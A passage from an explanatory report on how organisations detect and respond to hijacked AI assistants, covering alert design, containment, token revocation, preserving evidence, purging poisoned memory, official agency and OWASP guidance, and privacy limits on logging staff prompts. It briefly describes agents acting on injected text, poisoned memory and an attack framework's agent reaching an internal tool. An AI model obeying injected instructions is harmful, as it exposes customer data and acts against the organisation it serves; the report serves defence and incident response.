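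But a volume alert fires only when volume rises. The agent had access to the tool for five days, and WorkOS has not said how much it did in that time. It could have taken one customer's account history on 25 October without causing a spike.

Fixed rules would have had a better chance of catching the intrusion on the first day. The tool was open to the internet and accepted a credential that WorkOS had meant only for software development. An alert on any use of a development credential in a live system, or on any outside connection to an internal tool, could have fired at the first successful request. Neither should happen in normal work, so there would have been few false alarms.

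According to Bot Mutiny, WorkOS is adding alerts for unusual access patterns. It has also begun regularly testing its internet-facing systems with ARTEX, the attack framework the researcher's agent used. The tests may be the more valuable change, since the company should learn from them which of its alerts fire.

### What should happen after an alarm

An alarm is useful only if somebody knows what to do next. In slides hosted on NIST's website, Amazon Web Services (2026) reports that customers often improvise during an incident, and warns that killing an agent partway through a job can corrupt the systems that depend on its work. For example, stopping an assistant halfway through 300 refunds might leave nobody sure which customers had received their money.

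The response should match the evidence. If a detector found injected text but no tool call followed, Zenity advises quarantining the text and leaving the assistant alone. If the assistant acted on the text, the organisation should suspend the session. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre recommends disabling the assistant's tools or making them read-only, and requiring human approval for high-impact actions. It says these first steps should be reversible and should put stopping the harm ahead of everything else.

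Reversibility matters because so many alarms are false. Even if one alarm in three were real, automatically shutting the assistant down would disrupt two harmless sessions for every hijacked one. Making it read-only for 20 minutes while someone investigates would be much less disruptive. This fits advice from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners to automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. However, read-only access does not stop an intruder from reading customer records, so an assistant that handles them may need to be fully suspended.

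Revoking the assistant's tokens has to be a separate step because stolen tokens can keep working after a shutdown, as they did at Context.ai. The deployer should cancel the access and refresh tokens in each connected service and replace any API keys there by hand.

Before cleaning up, the company should save the session's records, including the email or document that may have caused the trouble. Deleting a malicious email may destroy the only copy of the instruction. The company also needs to ask vendors and connected services to keep their logs, since those may expire on a schedule the company doesn't control.

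The assistant may not be safe to switch back on even with new tokens. An outsider's text could still be in its stored memory, or someone could have changed its standing instructions, its list of tools or its permissions. The company should compare these settings with a saved copy and remove any memory whose origin it cannot explain. It should also look for the outsider's original text wherever the assistant might read it again, which in the bunq test would have been the customer's transaction history.

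Finally, someone has to trace where the intruder could have gone. Larsen and colleagues told Drift's customers to review every integration connected to the chatbot, search the exposed data for passwords and keys, replace any they found, and check whether anyone had used them. WorkOS closed public access to the tool on 30 October, and by 31 October had replaced the credentials of connected services and restricted all its other internal tools.

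### How the official guidance compares

The national agencies say the most about preparation. In guidance from May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise deployers to monitor everything an agent does, including its internal steps, and to rehearse their response to a compromised agent. In shorter advice from July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) again calls for continuous monitoring and comprehensive logs. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, in advice republished by the business site New Business, calls for response plans that cover failures, misuse and loss of control.

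The Digital Transformation Agency gives a more specific list of what to watch, including the order of an agent's actions, its use of tools and memory, and the error messages from failed tool calls. Failed calls are easy to overlook, but an assistant that suddenly starts requesting things it isn't allowed to have may be following somebody else's instructions, even if every request fails.

OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes free guidance on software security, focuses more on the incident itself. OWASP AI Exchange's *Input threats* recommends choosing in advance, for each detection method, a response that limits the damage and preserves evidence. The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *GenAI Incident Response Guide 1.0* (2025) is for security staff who may know little about AI.

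The OWASP GenAI Security Project follows NIST's general incident response lifecycle, which covers preparation, detection, containment and recovery, and learning from the event. It adds separate instructions for attacks on the AI system, on its supply chain and on the company that provides the model. These categories help a deployer work out whom to call. Investigating an injected email is largely the deployer's job, but resolving a theft like Drift's requires the vendor's help.

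The advice is broadly consistent, and a deployer could follow all of it, but one with a limited budget has to choose what to do first. The cases above suggest starting with logs in the connected systems and a few fixed rules, because both are cheap and neither depends on a detector's accuracy. The deployer can add a text classifier or an action monitor later, once it has measured how often they raise false alarms on its own traffic.

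### Does this mean spying on staff?

People tell assistants things they would not put in an email to their manager. An employee may ask for help wording a request for sick leave or a complaint about a colleague. If the company stores every prompt, it can read all of this, and a log kept to catch intruders could be used as evidence in a dispute about somebody's performance. Staff who suspect this may switch to a private chatbot, where the company has no records and no control.

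The stored logs are also a target, which is partly why Microsoft keeps the wording of prompts out of Copilot's general audit log. Bot Mutiny reports that an attack on a supplier of Warp, a programming tool with AI agents, exposed agents' logs. Warp's chief executive estimated that the incident might affect about 1% of users.

One way to protect staff is to delete the text quickly, but the retention period has to be longer than the time it takes to notice an intrusion, as Amazon's slides recommend. If Meta had kept conversations for only 30 days, it would have lost those from the first two weeks of the Instagram attack by the time it discovered the breach. Keeping them for 90 days would have covered that attack, but not the whole of an intrusion that nobody noticed for a year.

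Another reply is to restrict who can read the text. The company could require two people to approve access, require a reason tied to a particular alarm, and record every time someone opens a conversation. Access to any copies must be limited too. Soto, who works for the log-search company Splunk, shows how to export full Copilot conversations into its software, which makes them easier to search but also creates a second place where people could read them.

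The most convincing reply is to prioritise recording actions over recording text. All the signals in the table of past cases come from addresses, file lists, sign-ins and queries, and none requires reading anyone's prompts. A company could keep those records for a year and store the conversations briefly or not at all. Action records can still expose private information, since a file's name can be as private as its contents.

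Without the text of the conversation, AlignmentCheck cannot run, because it needs the user's request, and an investigator may be unable to tell whether the manager asked the assistant to send the contract. A workable compromise is to run such checks during the session, keep the result, and delete the conversation after 90 days unless an alarm has gone off. A program would still read everything staff type, and the company should tell them so before they use the assistant.
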